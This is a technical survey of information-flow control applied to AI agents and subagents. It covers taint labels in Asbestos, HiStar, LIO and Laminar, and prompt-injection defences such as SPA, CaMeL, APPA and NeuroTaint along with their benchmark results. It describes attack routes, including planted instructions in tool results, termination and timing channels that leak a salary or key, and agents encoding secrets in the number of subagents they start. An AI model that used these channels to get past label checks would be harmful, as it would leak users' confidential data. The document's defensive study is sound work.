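1. The base process loads its program and sets up its data before any user's request arrives. It then calls `ep_checkpoint` and never runs again, so its memory stays fixed.
2. When a message arrives at one of the base process's ports, the kernel creates an event process. The event process gets copies of the base process's send and receive labels, but no ports and no private memory. It reads the base process's memory, and the kernel copies a page for it only when it writes to that page.
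3. The kernel adds the message's taint to the event process's label and leaves the base process's label alone.
4. The event process opens a port of its own, handles the request and calls `ep_yield`. The kernel saves its labels, ports and changed pages, then suspends it. A later message to its port wakes it with that saved state.
5. Before it yields, the event process can call `ep_clean` to discard temporary changes and return to the base process's version of that memory. When the user logs off, it calls `ep_exit`, which discards everything it holds.

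Bob's event process therefore starts from the frozen base process, not from whatever ran last. Since the base process has never received any user's data, the label of Bob's event process is just the base process's label joined with the message's. Each user's event process has only that user's taint, however many users the worker has already served. This separation depends on the trusted program that matches connections to users, because a mistake there could send Alice's request to Bob's event process.

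The isolation covers memory and labels, but event processes still take turns running. An event process that waits for a message can hold up all the others, and a single event process can shut down the whole worker. Two event processes with the same taint can also send one bit of information to less tainted ones through the order in which they yield.

Event processes used little memory. The kernel's record of an event process takes 44 bytes, compared with 320 for the smallest ordinary process. In tests with a simple web service, each stored session used about 1.5 memory pages of 4 kilobytes each, so 10,000 sessions would take about 60 megabytes. A session in the middle of a request used eight more pages when the worker never cleaned up.

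The effect on speed was larger. Efstathopoulos and colleagues compared their server with Apache, a widely used web server, set up to fork a process for each request. The Asbestos server handled more connections per second than Apache until it had somewhat over 1,000 stored sessions, but only about half as many at 10,000. Labels caused part of the slowdown. Event processes keep the workers' labels short, but the trusted programs that deal with every user accumulate two categories for each one. With 10,000 sessions, these programs had labels with more than 20,000 entries, and the kernel's label operations slow down in proportion to a label's length.

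### Finding the boundaries in existing programs

Developers who want to use event processes have to write their program around `ep_checkpoint`. *Transparent DIFC* (Liu, Kandikuppa and Bates, 2022) argues that this kind of work is why systems like Asbestos, HiStar and Flume have seen little or no use outside research. Each system required developers to rewrite their programs, or add code to them, to set and remove labels. When programs had to work together, several teams had to coordinate their changes, and someone also had to modify the operating system or the programming language. The explanation is plausible but hard to test, since slow performance may also have put developers off.

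The T-DIFC system detects when a program starts working for a different user by using log messages that developers already added for another purpose. Servers commonly log events such as a successful login. An administrator writes a policy that names the program's log files and gives a text pattern to look for. When the program writes a matching line, code in the Linux kernel extracts the user's name from it and changes the process's label.

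For example, the file-transfer server ProFTPD forks a process for each client, and after a login it logs the process's ID and the user's name. An 11-line policy gives that process a tag with the user's name and limits its label to one tag, so Alice's process cannot read files that carry Bob's tag. Liu and colleagues found no measurable slowdown in ProFTPD with a realistic policy. They also found log entries that marked such boundaries in 15 of the 16 open-source programs they examined. Some programs write these entries only at detailed logging settings, and for five programs, including the database PostgreSQL, the policy they found was incomplete.

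However, a log entry does not clear the program's memory. When Asbestos starts an event process for Bob, Alice's data is not in it. If T-DIFC replaces Alice's tag with Bob's on a process that keeps running, her data may still be in memory, which would make the new label false. ProFTPD avoids this by starting a new process for each client. For the wiki program MoinMoin, Liu and colleagues configure the web server so that no thread handles data from several clients. They also assume that no attacker has taken control of the labelled program, so their guarantee is much weaker than the one Asbestos gives for its workers.

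### What makes a fresh subagent tainted

Agents can start a child clean more easily than most programs can, because a language model is much like a frozen base process. Running the model does not change its parameters, so a subagent with a new transcript keeps nothing from earlier transcripts. The harness also creates each subagent itself, so it doesn't have to infer from logs where one begins.

But the starting state includes more than the model. In Claude Code, for example, it includes the project's instruction files. If the payroll assistant has written to those files, the subagent may have a salary in its transcript before it reads its task prompt. Tool descriptions are also part of the starting state, and an attacker may have written one of them.

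For the inputs and the decision, Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, provide a useful rule. In their system, a model called the planner writes a complete plan for each user request before any tool runs. A checker then works out a label for every step. It uses a program-counter label, *pc*, which is the label of the information that determines whether the current step runs. In the notation used so far, a step *s* with inputs x1, …, xn has the label

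L(s) = pc ⊔ L(x1) ⊔ … ⊔ L(xn).

If the plan branches on a test, the checker joins the label of the tested data to *pc* in both branches. If the plan repeats some steps for each item in a list, the checker joins the list's label to *pc* for those steps.

SPA's plans call tools and do not create subagents, but a harness could treat the creation of a subagent as another step. Suppose the payroll assistant has already read the salaries, and the subagent's starting state is clean:

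| How the exchange-rate subagent starts | Label of the prompt | Label of the decision | Subagent's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harness sends a fixed prompt at nine every morning | {} | {} | {} |
| The harness does the same, but copies the currency from the supplier's invoice | {supplier} | {} | {supplier} |
| The assistant decides when to send the fixed prompt | {} | {payroll} | {payroll} |
| The assistant writes the prompt | {payroll} | {payroll} | {payroll} |
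| A plan sends the fixed prompt only if an employee is paid in euros | {} | {payroll} | {payroll} |

The morning subagent can use the web even though the assistant has already read the salaries, because nothing in the payroll file can affect the subagent's prompt or creation. Copying the currency from the invoice adds the taint *supplier*, which limits what the subagent may influence but does not stop it from using public websites.

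A fixed prompt is not enough for a subagent to start clean if the assistant decides when to send it, since the assistant could encode a salary in the number of subagents it starts. If the assistant writes the prompt, having a second model rewrite it would not remove the taint. SPA can pass text to an isolated model that has no tools, but the output keeps the labels of the inputs. Girrens and Wang give the example of an untrusted email, whose summary is as untrusted as the email.

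In the last row of the table, the prompt is fixed and the planner may never have seen the payroll file, but the website's owner would still learn from the request that some employee is paid in euros. SPA's checker would add *payroll* to *pc* inside the branch and reject the plan, because {payroll} ⊑ {} is false. It would also reject a plan that contacted the website only if nobody was paid in euros, because that request would reveal that nobody was.

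SPA makes this check before the plan runs. The outcome depends on the labels, not the salaries, so a rejection reveals nothing about the salaries, unlike the missing messages that leak secrets in a system with floating labels. A smaller leak remains because SPA abandons the whole request if a tool fails. If that happens inside a branch that depends on the payroll file, a later public step does not happen, and an observer who expected that step can infer which branch ran.

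The plan can avoid the problem by fetching the euro rate every time, even when it isn't needed. If the choice of currency depends on the payroll file, the plan can download a full table of exchange rates, and the assistant can then pick the right row in private. The website's owner sees the same request whatever the file contains. This requires a larger download but no declassification privilege.

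### Label explosion

Most tasks are harder to prepare for than an exchange-rate lookup. Once the payroll assistant has read the salaries, everything it writes carries the payroll label, and each new source it reads may add another. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the result "label explosion", where every piece of data eventually has every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

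One possible response is to label smaller units. According to the paper, a transcript has no obvious units to label, because a model processes it as a stream of tokens, or fragments of text, whose boundaries do not show which passages belong together. The paper suggests using existing divisions, such as individual messages, the roles of system, user and tool, or the website that a passage came from. Smaller units would help when a harness copies a passage into a subagent's prompt, because the copy needs only that passage's label. They would not help when the assistant writes the prompt itself, since any passage in its transcript may have influenced the wording.

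The paper proposes three research directions for text that a model writes. A system could estimate how much information an output contains about each input. It could remove or alter an input and measure whether the model's actions change. Or it could analyze the model's internal workings well enough to trace the influence directly. The paper presents these as open problems and does not test them.

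### Keeping tainted data away from the planner

A harness does not have to estimate how much the salaries influenced a prompt if the model that wrote the prompt never read the salaries. In FIDES, the system from Costa and colleagues, the harness can store a tool's result in a variable. The planner can pass that variable to another tool by name without reading its contents, so the planner's label does not change.

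*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which separates planning from reading more strictly. As Girrens and Wang describe it, one model turns the user's request into a program, and another reads untrusted results but cannot change the program. Each value in the program carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it.

In a system like this, the planner could write the exchange-rate prompt in its own words even if the same program opened the payroll file, because the salaries would stay in a variable that the planner never reads. As long as the program creates the subagent unconditionally, the prompt needs only the labels of the user's request and of any values the program inserts. This makes the prompt's label much narrower than the label of everything the task has touched.

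SPA extends the idea to a series of requests. It stores the results of each request with their labels, but shows the next planner only a description of each result. The earlier planner wrote that description before any tool ran, so a malicious web page could not have influenced it. The new planner in effect starts clean, but can still write plans that use earlier results. When a task needed an earlier result and SPA had stored one, the new plan retrieved it 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% of the time with them.

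Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, messaging, travel and banking tasks in which attackers plant instructions in tool results. They also turned its 97 tasks into series of two to five requests. Both the planner and the isolated reader used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano:

| | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests, no label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% |
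| Single requests, label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Series of requests, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Series of requests, label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Attacks rarely succeeded even without the label checks, so the checks had almost nothing to prevent. The comparison did not include an ordinary agent with the same model, so it doesn't show how much of this resistance came from SPA's design and how much from the model. The attacks were also a weak test of stored results, as Girrens and Wang acknowledge, because few were suited to taking effect in a later request.

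The loss of completed tasks is large, but label explosion is probably not the main reason. SPA labels each value separately, so a planner's long transcript does not taint everything it writes. The checks stopped about 53% of the single-request runs, typically because a plan passed an untrusted result to a tool that required trusted input. If an agent pays an invoice using the account number printed on it, the payment does depend on the invoice, so even a more precise label would include that dependence.

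Girrens and Wang suggest labelling the fields of a result separately, setting a different trust requirement for each of a tool's inputs, or raising a value's trust after an explicit check. Labelling fields separately would help when only part of a result is untrusted, but the account number on an unvetted invoice would still need a check. Most of these failures concerned integrity, so the results are weak evidence of how many failures secrecy labels such as *payroll* would cause.

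SPA has a stricter mode that also keeps tool descriptions out of the planner's starting state. The planner describes the tools it needs, and the harness tries to match these descriptions to the available tools. This protects the plan from malicious tool descriptions, but it reduced the share of single-request tasks completed without label checks from 53.0% to 14.1%. About three quarters of the runs failed because the harness could not find a match. For most uses, it would be more practical to have someone review the tool descriptions in advance and treat them as part of the trusted starting state.

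### Estimating what influenced a prompt

Many agents cannot plan everything in advance because they have to read one result before they know what to do next. For these agents, some researchers have tried to narrow the label on text that a model writes after reading tainted data. Permissive information-flow analysis (2024) gives an output only the labels of the inputs estimated to have influenced it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to whole agent runs after they finish.

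The NeuroTaint system checks whether an untrusted source influenced a sensitive action, such as sending an email. It first compares the source with the contents of the action, looking for shared text, passages with a similar meaning, and a unique code that it attached to the source. If it finds nothing, it gives another model the agent's history with neutral text in place of the source, and that model judges whether the agent would have taken the same action. This second test can detect a malicious web page that made the agent choose a different tool, even if none of the page's text appears in the result.

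Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks and designed half of the scenarios to contain a flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive action. NeuroTaint detected 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. Their version of FIDES detected 108 and raised 106 false alarms.

This comparison probably overstates NeuroTaint's advantage. FIDES tracks what could have influenced an action, so many of its false alarms are cases where its rule worked as intended. Its missed flows are harder to explain, since a label that joins everything in a transcript should not lose a source within a single session. In four of the frameworks, the FIDES version flagged nothing, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and suggests it was not tracking those frameworks' tools properly.

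The benchmark also counts a flow as present whenever the scenario was designed to include one, even if the agent ignores the planted text. When Cai and colleagues replaced the agent's model, GPT-4.1 mini, with Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's detection rate fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. They attribute the fall partly to the stronger model blocking attacks before they reached the sensitive action.

A harness could use a similar estimate to decide whether an exchange-rate prompt needs the payroll taint. The estimate would catch a salary that the assistant had copied by accident, but an attacker who controls the assistant can choose flows that it is likely to miss. Seven of NeuroTaint's 13 misses involved information that changed form over several steps, and three involved influence on the agent's choice of action. An attacker could similarly encode a salary in the wording of an ordinary question about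 exchange rates. The second model might miss this, since it only predicts what the agent would have done instead of running the agent again.

Even an accurate estimate can leak the secret if it determines the label. Suppose the assistant writes 100 exchange-rate prompts, each mentioning a different possible salary. An estimator that compares the prompts with the payroll file might taint only the prompt with the correct figure. The harness would keep that subagent off the web and let the other 99 through, so the website's owner could identify the salary from the missing request. If the harness instead tainted everything the assistant wrote after reading the file, it would block all 100 requests and reveal nothing.

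Removing a taint because of an estimate therefore releases information, and someone who holds the declassification privilege for that category should make the decision. NeuroTaint avoids this problem because it only audits logs. Its wrong estimates may mislead an investigator, but they do not give a subagent access to the web.

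## What the child's answer does to the parent's label

When a child finishes, its parent usually wants to read the answer. The answer carries the child's label, because anything the child has read may have influenced it. Reading the answer therefore changes the parent's label:

L(parent) ← L(parent) ⊔ L(answer).

An answer from an untainted child doesn't change the parent's label, since joining {} to a label adds nothing. But parents often create a child to do reading that would taint the parent. If the payroll assistant has a subagent read the supplier's page and then reads the subagent's summary, the assistant still gains the *supplier* taint, only later than if it had read the page itself.

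The rule is strict because the summary may repeat an instruction from the page. A parent can avoid the taint if a program with the right privilege removes it from the answer, or if the parent passes the answer on without reading it. Some agent systems also restrict the answer to a few permitted values, which limits how much it can convey, but it can still be false or reveal a secret.

### The virus scanner's report

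HiStar's *wrap* program can read the virus scanner's report without taking on the user's taint. In their 2011 account, Zeldovich and colleagues describe each thread with two sets, its label and the categories it owns. The kernel ignores the categories a thread owns when it checks what that thread may read or write. If *u* is the category that keeps the user's files secret, the secrecy labels are:

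| | Label | Owns |
|---|---|---|
| User's files | {u} | |
| Virus scanner | {u} | Nothing |
| *wrap* | {} | u |
| Terminal and network | {} | |

The scanner's report carries *u*. If an ordinary parent read the report, its label would rise to {u} and, like the scanner, it could no longer write to the terminal. *wrap* owns *u*, so its label stays at {} when it reads the report, and it can show the report to the user.

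A child also passes information to its parent outside its report. Unix notifies a parent when its child exits and provides an exit status, a number that usually indicates success or failure. HiStar's Unix library stores the exit status in a labelled block of memory, so a parent must pass the ordinary label check to read it.

Besides the gate that lets a tainted child announce its exit, the library can provide gates for requesting a different storage quota and for creating a file. File creation releases the most information, because the child chooses the file's name. Zeldovich and colleagues consider all three gates acceptable for programs that only need to prevent accidental leaks. A stricter program can fix the quota in advance and release only the exit. *wrap* is stricter still. It does not give the scanner the standard gate, and it kills the scanner after a period of time to limit slow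 leaks. In their test, scanning a 100-megabyte file took 18.7 seconds with or without *wrap*.

The arrangement protects the user's privacy but does not make the report accurate. A compromised scanner could report an infected file as clean, and *wrap* would display the result. It also matters that *wrap* is a short, ordinary program, because if a language model held the privilege and read the report, text in the report could persuade it to release something else. A harness should therefore use ordinary code to remove taints.

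### Getting a privilege back on return

*wrap* keeps its privilege while the scanner runs. A HiStar thread can also leave a privilege behind during a call and recover it afterwards. This is how a client gets an answer from the signing service that splits into an untainted parent and a tainted copy:

1. The client's thread creates a category *t* to protect its data. It also creates a return gate, which leads back into the client's own program and restores the thread's privileges. Only a thread that owns another new category, *r*, may enter this gate.
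2. The thread sets aside some of the client's storage for the tainted copy. It cannot use the service's storage once it is tainted, because writing there could reveal the client's data to the service.
3. The thread enters the service with the *t* taint and computes the signature in the tainted copy. It owns *r* but no longer owns *t*.
4. It enters the return gate, regains ownership of *t* and removes the taint from the signature.

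The service's code handles the data but never holds the right to release it. The category *r* prevents other threads from entering the return gate and gaining the client's privileges. The client still has to decide whether to publish the signature, since a malicious service could have hidden some of the data in it.

HiStar's login program uses a similar call and reduces the answer to one bit. A mistyped user name could connect the program to a malicious password checker, so the program taints the thread that carries the password to the checker. If the password is correct, the checker grants the thread a category that the login program can exchange for the user's privileges. Otherwise, it grants nothing. Zeldovich and colleagues conclude that even a malicious checker can leak only one bit about the password.

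The answer also gives the person at the keyboard one bit about the real password, namely whether the guess was right. One bit is usually harmless, but repeated guesses can reveal more, so the genuine checker limits the number of guesses for each login attempt and logs every attempt.

### Restoring the caller's label in LIO

A HiStar caller recovers its old label because it owns the category, whereas LIO, a Haskell library, lets a caller keep its old label without owning anything. *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in Haskell* (Stefan, Russo and colleagues, 2011) describes LIO, which gives each computation a floating label and a clearance.

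LIO also has sealed values, which carry their own labels. A program can store a sealed value or pass it to another function without any effect on its current label. The label rises only when the program opens the value. A program that opens values from many sources would soon accumulate all their labels, so LIO provides a function called `toLabeled`, which works as follows:

1. It records the caller's current label.
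2. It runs a subcomputation, whose label may rise.
3. It seals the result with a label that covers everything the subcomputation observed.
4. It restores the caller's label and returns the sealed result.

For example, a program labelled {} can use `toLabeled` to compute the average salary. The subcomputation's label rises to {payroll}, but the program receives a sealed average and its own label stays at {}. It can still use the network afterwards because it hasn't read the average.

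Errors can leak information, just as results can. If a subcomputation failed only when a salary was above some figure, an ordinary error message would tell the caller that the salary was above that figure. *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions* (2012) extends the approach to exceptions, the errors that interrupt a computation.

### A subcomputation that never ends

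The caller can see that the subcomputation has finished, even if it cannot see the result. A malicious program can use this to leak a salary:

1. It sends the number 0 to a public website.
2. It uses `toLabeled` to run a subcomputation that opens the salary and loops forever if the salary equals that number.
3. If the subcomputation finishes, the program adds 100 to the number, sends the new number to the website and runs the test again.

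If the salary is $52,000, the program gets stuck after its 521st message, and the last number the website received is the salary. The program's label was {} every time it sent a message.

This attack is practical for a salary but not for a long encryption key, because the number of steps grows with the number of possible values. The abstract of *Addressing covert termination and timing channels in concurrent information flow systems* (2012) similarly describes the leak as limited in a program that does one thing at a time, but more dangerous when many threads run at once. Each thread can then test a different bit of the secret. For example, thread 7 could loop forever if the seventh bit is 1 and otherwise send a message to the website. With 128 threads, the pattern of missing messages would reveal a 128-bit key.

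The 2012 system runs computations that might behave this way in separate threads. The caller continues immediately, so its next public step does not depend on whether the other thread ever finishes. If the caller later needs the result, it has to wait for that thread, and the wait conveys information.

The caller therefore has to raise its label before it starts to wait. If it waited at {} and the other thread never finished, an observer would notice that the caller had stopped sending public messages and could infer something about the secret. If the caller raises its label to {payroll} first, its public messages stop whether or not the other thread finishes. HiStar and Flume require the same order for messages, where the receiver must accept the taint before it sees the contents.

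Some versions of the library still offer the original `toLabeled` as an option. The source code of *LIO.Labeled* on Hackage, the public archive of Haskell packages, includes the function only if the person building the library sets a flag.

Separate threads can still leak secrets through timing. In *A Library for Removing Cache-based Attacks in Concurrent Information Flow Systems*, Buiras, Levy and colleagues (2013) found such a leak in LIO, where one thread's use of the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, can affect how quickly another thread runs. They proposed scheduling the threads' work differently to prevent this.

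### Security regions in Laminar

*Laminar*, by Roy, Bond and colleagues, provides something similar for Java programs. A security region is a block of code with its own secrecy and integrity labels. A thread that holds only a⁺, the right to add Alice's tag, can enter a region labelled {a} and read her calendar. When the region ends, the thread's label returns to {}, even though the thread has no right to remove the tag.

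This is safe because a region with a secrecy label cannot return a value, and code outside it cannot read local variables the region has written. The region can leave its results only in labelled objects, which the thread must enter another suitable region to read. These objects serve the same purpose as LIO's sealed values.

Laminar also has the termination leak. Suppose code in a region labelled {a} writes to a public variable only if a secret value is true. Laminar stops the program to prevent the write when the value is true, and lets it continue when the value is false. Anyone who can see whether the program stopped learns the value. Roy and colleagues acknowledge the leak but consider such channels slow and hard to exploit. Their view is reasonable for a long key, but the counting attack on the salary would work in Laminar too.

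### Answers that the parent does not read

In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern for AI agents that handle untrusted data. *Language-Based Agent Control* describes it as pairing a quarantined model, which reads the data but has no tools, with a privileged model, which has tools but never sees the data. The quarantined model's answer goes into a variable that the privileged model can pass to a tool without reading, as in FIDES, so an instruction planted in the data cannot affect which tools the privileged model calls.

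The quarantined model is a subagent whose answer stays sealed. *Language-Based Agent Control* reproduces this arrangement with LIO but relaxes the ban on tools. In its harness, ELBA, an agent acts by writing a short Haskell program, which ELBA checks before running. The program can call another agent, and the parent can wrap that call in `toLabeled`. The subagent's label rises as it reads untrusted data, and it can use only the tools whose rules its current label satisfies.

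For example, a parent can ask a subagent to read some web pages and write a message to a colleague. The parent receives the message as a sealed value and passes it to the messaging tool. The tool checks the message's label against the recipient, and the parent's label never changes.

Sealing works well here because the parent doesn't need to read the message. It helps less when the parent has to act on the answer. If the payroll assistant must decide whether to pay an invoice, it has to open the subagent's answer, which raises the assistant's label.

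*Language-Based Agent Control* tested ELBA on the 21 Slack tasks in AgentDojo, each paired with five planted attacks. The four models tested resisted all 105 combinations even without label rules, so the ordinary attacks could not show whether the rules worked. The experimenters then simulated the worst case. Whenever a subagent received data containing the attack's marker, they replaced the subagent's whole prompt with that data, so that the attacker's text became its only instruction. They ran the 105 combinations seven times for each model:

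| Model | Attacks that succeeded without label rules | Attacks that succeeded with label rules | Tasks completed without label rules | Tasks completed with label rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 42% | 0% | 71% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 37% | 0% | 76% | 42% |
| GPT 5.4 | 16% | 0% | 76% | 46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 27% | 0% | 67% | 40% |

AgentDojo's scorer counted 29 of the 2,940 runs with label rules as successful attacks because the agent had opened a particular web address. The experimenters reviewed these runs by hand and found that none had broken the security policy, so they counted the attacks as resisted.

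This is a much better test of the rules than the ordinary attacks, because it doesn't depend on the model noticing that something is wrong. However, it covers only five attack goals in one set of tasks, and it scored only what the agents did with their tools. It would not have detected a leak that `toLabeled` allows, in which a subagent reveals a secret by never finishing.

The rules also cut the task completion rate by 23 to 33 percentage points, because they blocked legitimate actions as well as attacks. The drop was larger for CaMeL, which keeps planning and reading strictly apart. With label rules and no attack, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. ELBA took about three times as long, mainly because its agents call the model again as they read new data.

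### How an APPA branch ends

An APPA child's reading changes only its own label until the branch ends. Kravchenko and colleagues allow the branch to end in three ways.

The parent can abandon the child. The parent then receives no answer and its label stays the same, although any effects of the child's tool calls remain in the shared log.

The child can return a labeled value. If the label would restrict the parent further, the parent has to explicitly accept the restriction before it receives the value. This is the default rule, except that the parent can refuse.

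The child can also return a value that has passed a check. One kind of check uses a sanitizer, an approved program that removes sensitive content. In one of Kravchenko and colleagues' test tasks, the agent has to give another office the name of a new employee's "onboarding buddy". The name is in a confidential personnel file, and a sanitizer removes the other personal details.

The other kind of check uses a schema, a fixed description of the answer's format. The parent must choose the schema when it creates the child, before the child reads anything untrusted. The schema can allow true-or-false values, numbers within a set range, choices from a fixed list, and limited combinations of these. It cannot allow free text, so the child cannot pass on a planted instruction in words.

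The people who set up the system, not the schema check, determine the answer's label. They decide whether an answer that fits the schema may count as trusted, and who may see it. If they have not made that decision, the answer stays untrusted.

### An answer with four possible values

Suppose the assistant creates a subagent with the label {} to check the supplier's page for the status of an order. The schema allows four answers: "delivered", "in transit", "delayed" and "unknown". The subagent reads the page, and its label rises to {supplier}. Meanwhile, the assistant reads the payroll file, so its label is {payroll} when the subagent finishes:

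| How the subagent ends | What the assistant receives | Assistant's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant abandons it | Nothing | {payroll} |
| It returns a written summary | Any text | {payroll, supplier} |
| It returns one of the four values, and nobody has approved them as trusted | At most 2 bits | {payroll, supplier} |
| It returns one of the four values, which the company has approved as trusted | At most 2 bits | {payroll} |

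The answer carries at most 2 bits because there are four possible answers (log₂ 4 = 2). Text on the page cannot give the assistant a new account number or an instruction to email the salaries.

But the page can make the subagent choose the wrong value. If the company pays for goods on delivery, a dishonest supplier can collect the remaining $700 of the assistant's spending limit for goods it never sent, just by getting the subagent to answer "delivered". The false answer fits the schema as well as a true one would, so reducing the answer to a single bit, "delivered" or "not delivered", would not help.

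An answer that fits a schema can still leak secret data. Suppose an assistant labelled {} has a subagent read the payroll file and report which of four bands a salary falls into. If the harness treated the checked answer as public, it would release 2 bits of the salary. The assistant could then create another subagent to divide that band into four, and repeat the process. Five answers could distinguish 4⁵ = 1,024 values, enough to identify any salary up to $100,000 to the nearest hundred dollars. The answer should therefore keep the label {payroll} unless someone with the right to remove that taint approves its release. That person also needs to limit the total number of answers, as HiStar's password checker limits guesses.

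A subagent can exceed the 2-bit limit if it can also fail to answer, because five possible outcomes can convey about 2.3 bits. The time at which it answers can convey more. A harness can prevent both by delivering every answer at a fixed time and substituting "unknown" if the subagent has not returned a valid value by then.

Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious child can choose a false value and that a schema does not remove secrecy restrictions. In their main example, which depends on the approval of a checked answer, a support agent has a child read a public issue tracker and return a ticket number, a severity and the affected component, and the parent's label stays the same. An attacker who posts on the tracker could still make the child report the wrong severity or someone else's ticket.

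The policies in their tests handle the problem more carefully. In email-sorting tasks, the only permitted categories are "normal" and "spam", so a malicious email cannot be marked "important". In another group of tasks, a checked answer gets an intermediate level of trust. The agent may show it to the user, but may not save it to memory or use it to delegate work. Similarly, a company could let the supplier's answer of "delivered" prompt an employee to check the delivery, but not trigger a payment.

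### How well APPA's branches work

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They used the 24 tasks of AgentThreatBench, an existing benchmark, and 20 office tasks of their own, called Bench-Corp. In half the runs, they also told the model to take shortcuts and follow instructions it found in the data. They did not use AgentDojo, partly because current models resist its attacks too easily. Luna followed none of the planted instructions in 160 runs without any defence.

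The main comparison covered 6,600 runs of APPA and other configurations. In the 1,320 runs where APPA enforced its full policy, no attack succeeded, and APPA completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, depending on the model, benchmark and prompt. On AgentThreatBench, attacks succeeded in 40.0% to 69.2% of unprotected agents' runs when the prompt encouraged the model to follow embedded instructions.

The 1,320 runs produced no successes, but they cover only 44 tasks, each run 30 times with different models and prompts. More repetitions would not reveal a weakness that none of those tasks exposes, so the result is weaker evidence than zero successes in 1,320 independent runs, which would suggest a true success rate below about 0.2%.

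To find out how much the branches contribute, Kravchenko and colleagues removed them and ran Luna on Bench-Corp again. In a separate test, they kept the branches but removed the remedies, which are the steps APPA suggests after it blocks a call, such as asking for approval:

| Version of APPA | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.0% | 0% |
| Without child branches | 56.5% | 0% |
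| Without remedies | 35.0% | 0% |

Attacks failed in all three versions, so the checks on tool calls were enough to stop them. The branches helped the agent finish its work afterwards. In one task, the agent has to answer a question on a public forum and then file an internal ticket. If the agent reads the forum itself, it becomes too untrusted to file the ticket, but if a child reads the forum, the parent can still file it.

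The drop from 88.0% to 56.5% probably overstates what branches would add to ordinary work. Kravchenko and colleagues designed Bench-Corp to exercise APPA's own features, and many of its tasks involve reading confidential or untrusted material and then taking an action that needs a cleaner label. They describe the two reduced versions as exploratory. They ran them after the complete version, with only one model, and the effects of the two removals overlap, so the losses cannot be added together.

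On AgentThreatBench's memory tasks, APPA also completed fewer runs than one of the FIDES configurations under the ordinary prompt (71 of 150 across the three models, compared with 150 of 150). That configuration did not check what passed from the agent's memory to the user, and 103 of 150 attacks succeeded against it when the prompt encouraged the model to follow embedded instructions. Some of APPA's failures came from the schemas. In three of the ten tasks, the child usually returned a correct answer in the format the schema permitted, but the scorer marked it wrong because it lacked the exact phrase required.

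## Whose limits the child's actions count against

Some rules depend on what an agent has done, which its label does not record. Paying an invoice gives the payroll assistant no new information, so the assistant's label doesn't change. Labels also don't record repetition or order. Reading the payroll file ten times gives the same label as reading it once, because L ⊔ L = L. The label {payroll, supplier} doesn't show which document the assistant read first, because L1 ⊔ L2 = L2 ⊔ L1.

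A harness needs the action log to enforce rules of this sort. With subagents, it also has to determine whether to record a child's actions in the child's own log, its parent's, or one shared by the whole spawn tree.

### Rules that depend on history

A history-dependent rule allows or forbids an action according to which actions came before it. The payroll assistant might have three:

- **Never after:** nobody who has changed a supplier's bank details may then pay that supplier.
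- **Only after:** the assistant may pay for goods only after an employee has confirmed the delivery.
- **At most so much:** the assistant may spend at most $1,000.

APPA, the system from Kravchenko and colleagues, expresses the first two kinds as tests on the set E of effects that its agents have completed. The test prior(k) passes if k ∈ E, and no_prior(k) passes if k ∉ E. An agent that fails a prior test can perform the missing step and try again. Because E only grows, an agent that fails a no_prior test can't repair the failure and needs approval from someone with the authority to waive the rule. For spending limits, whoever deploys APPA can add trusted code that totals the amounts in the log.

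*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) uses a session's history of actions to stop data theft. An agent may have permission to read confidential documents and to send email outside the company, but using both can leak a document. Muruaga's system keeps one record, outside the agents, of the types of action used in a session, and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. It can also forbid longer sequences, because an attacker can avoid a forbidden pair by adding a step, such as copying the document to another file before sending it.

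Muruaga tested the system by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, so the results didn't depend on whether the model resisted the attack. Across four groups of AgentDojo tasks, attacks that sent data or money out succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without the system and never with it. On the InjecAgent benchmark, the system blocked all 544 data-stealing attacks when the list of forbidden pairs was complete. With one pair missing, 39.9% of them succeeded, so the protection depends heavily on whoever writes the list.

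The system also reduced AgentDojo task completion by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human could approve actions, and by 13.9 points otherwise. Rules about pairs of action types control information only coarsely. For example, a rule against reading and then emailing would stop the assistant from emailing a supplier after it had read a public exchange rate, unless the user's declared task overrode the rule. Labels can distinguish the exchange rate from a salary, so it makes sense to use them for rules about information and keep the log for rules about effects.

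### The Chinese Wall

In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), Brewer and Nash formalized a rule from finance that an analyst who has inside information about one company must not advise its competitor. They group each company's files into a dataset, and group the datasets of competing companies into a conflict-of-interest class. An analyst may open a file only if it belongs to a dataset the analyst has already opened, or to a class in which the analyst has opened nothing.

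Suppose a system holds datasets for Bank A, Oil Company A and Oil Company B. A new analyst may open any of them. After opening Oil Company A's files, the analyst may still open Bank A's but not Oil Company B's. Opening Oil Company B's files first would instead block access to Oil Company A's. The system therefore keeps a table N with a row for each analyst and a column for each file, and sets N(u, r) to true when analyst u opens file r.

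Brewer and Nash argued that Bell-LaPadula, the military security model of the time, could not express this policy. In their version of that model, an administrator gives each analyst a fixed set of permitted datasets. If one analyst falls ill and another takes over a client, the permitted set does not show whether the second analyst has already opened a competitor's files. A floating label would show this, because it gains a taint for each dataset the analyst opens. *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* (Sandhu, 1992) later returned to the problem, using a lattice of labels.

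The policy is harder to apply when one analyst can use several processes. Suppose an analyst's assistant creates a subagent before opening any files. The assistant then opens Oil Company A's files, and the subagent opens Oil Company B's. Each process's record lists only one oil company, so each complies with the policy. But both work for the same analyst, who now has access to both companies' secrets. Copying the assistant's record into the subagent when it is created does not help, because the record is still empty then.

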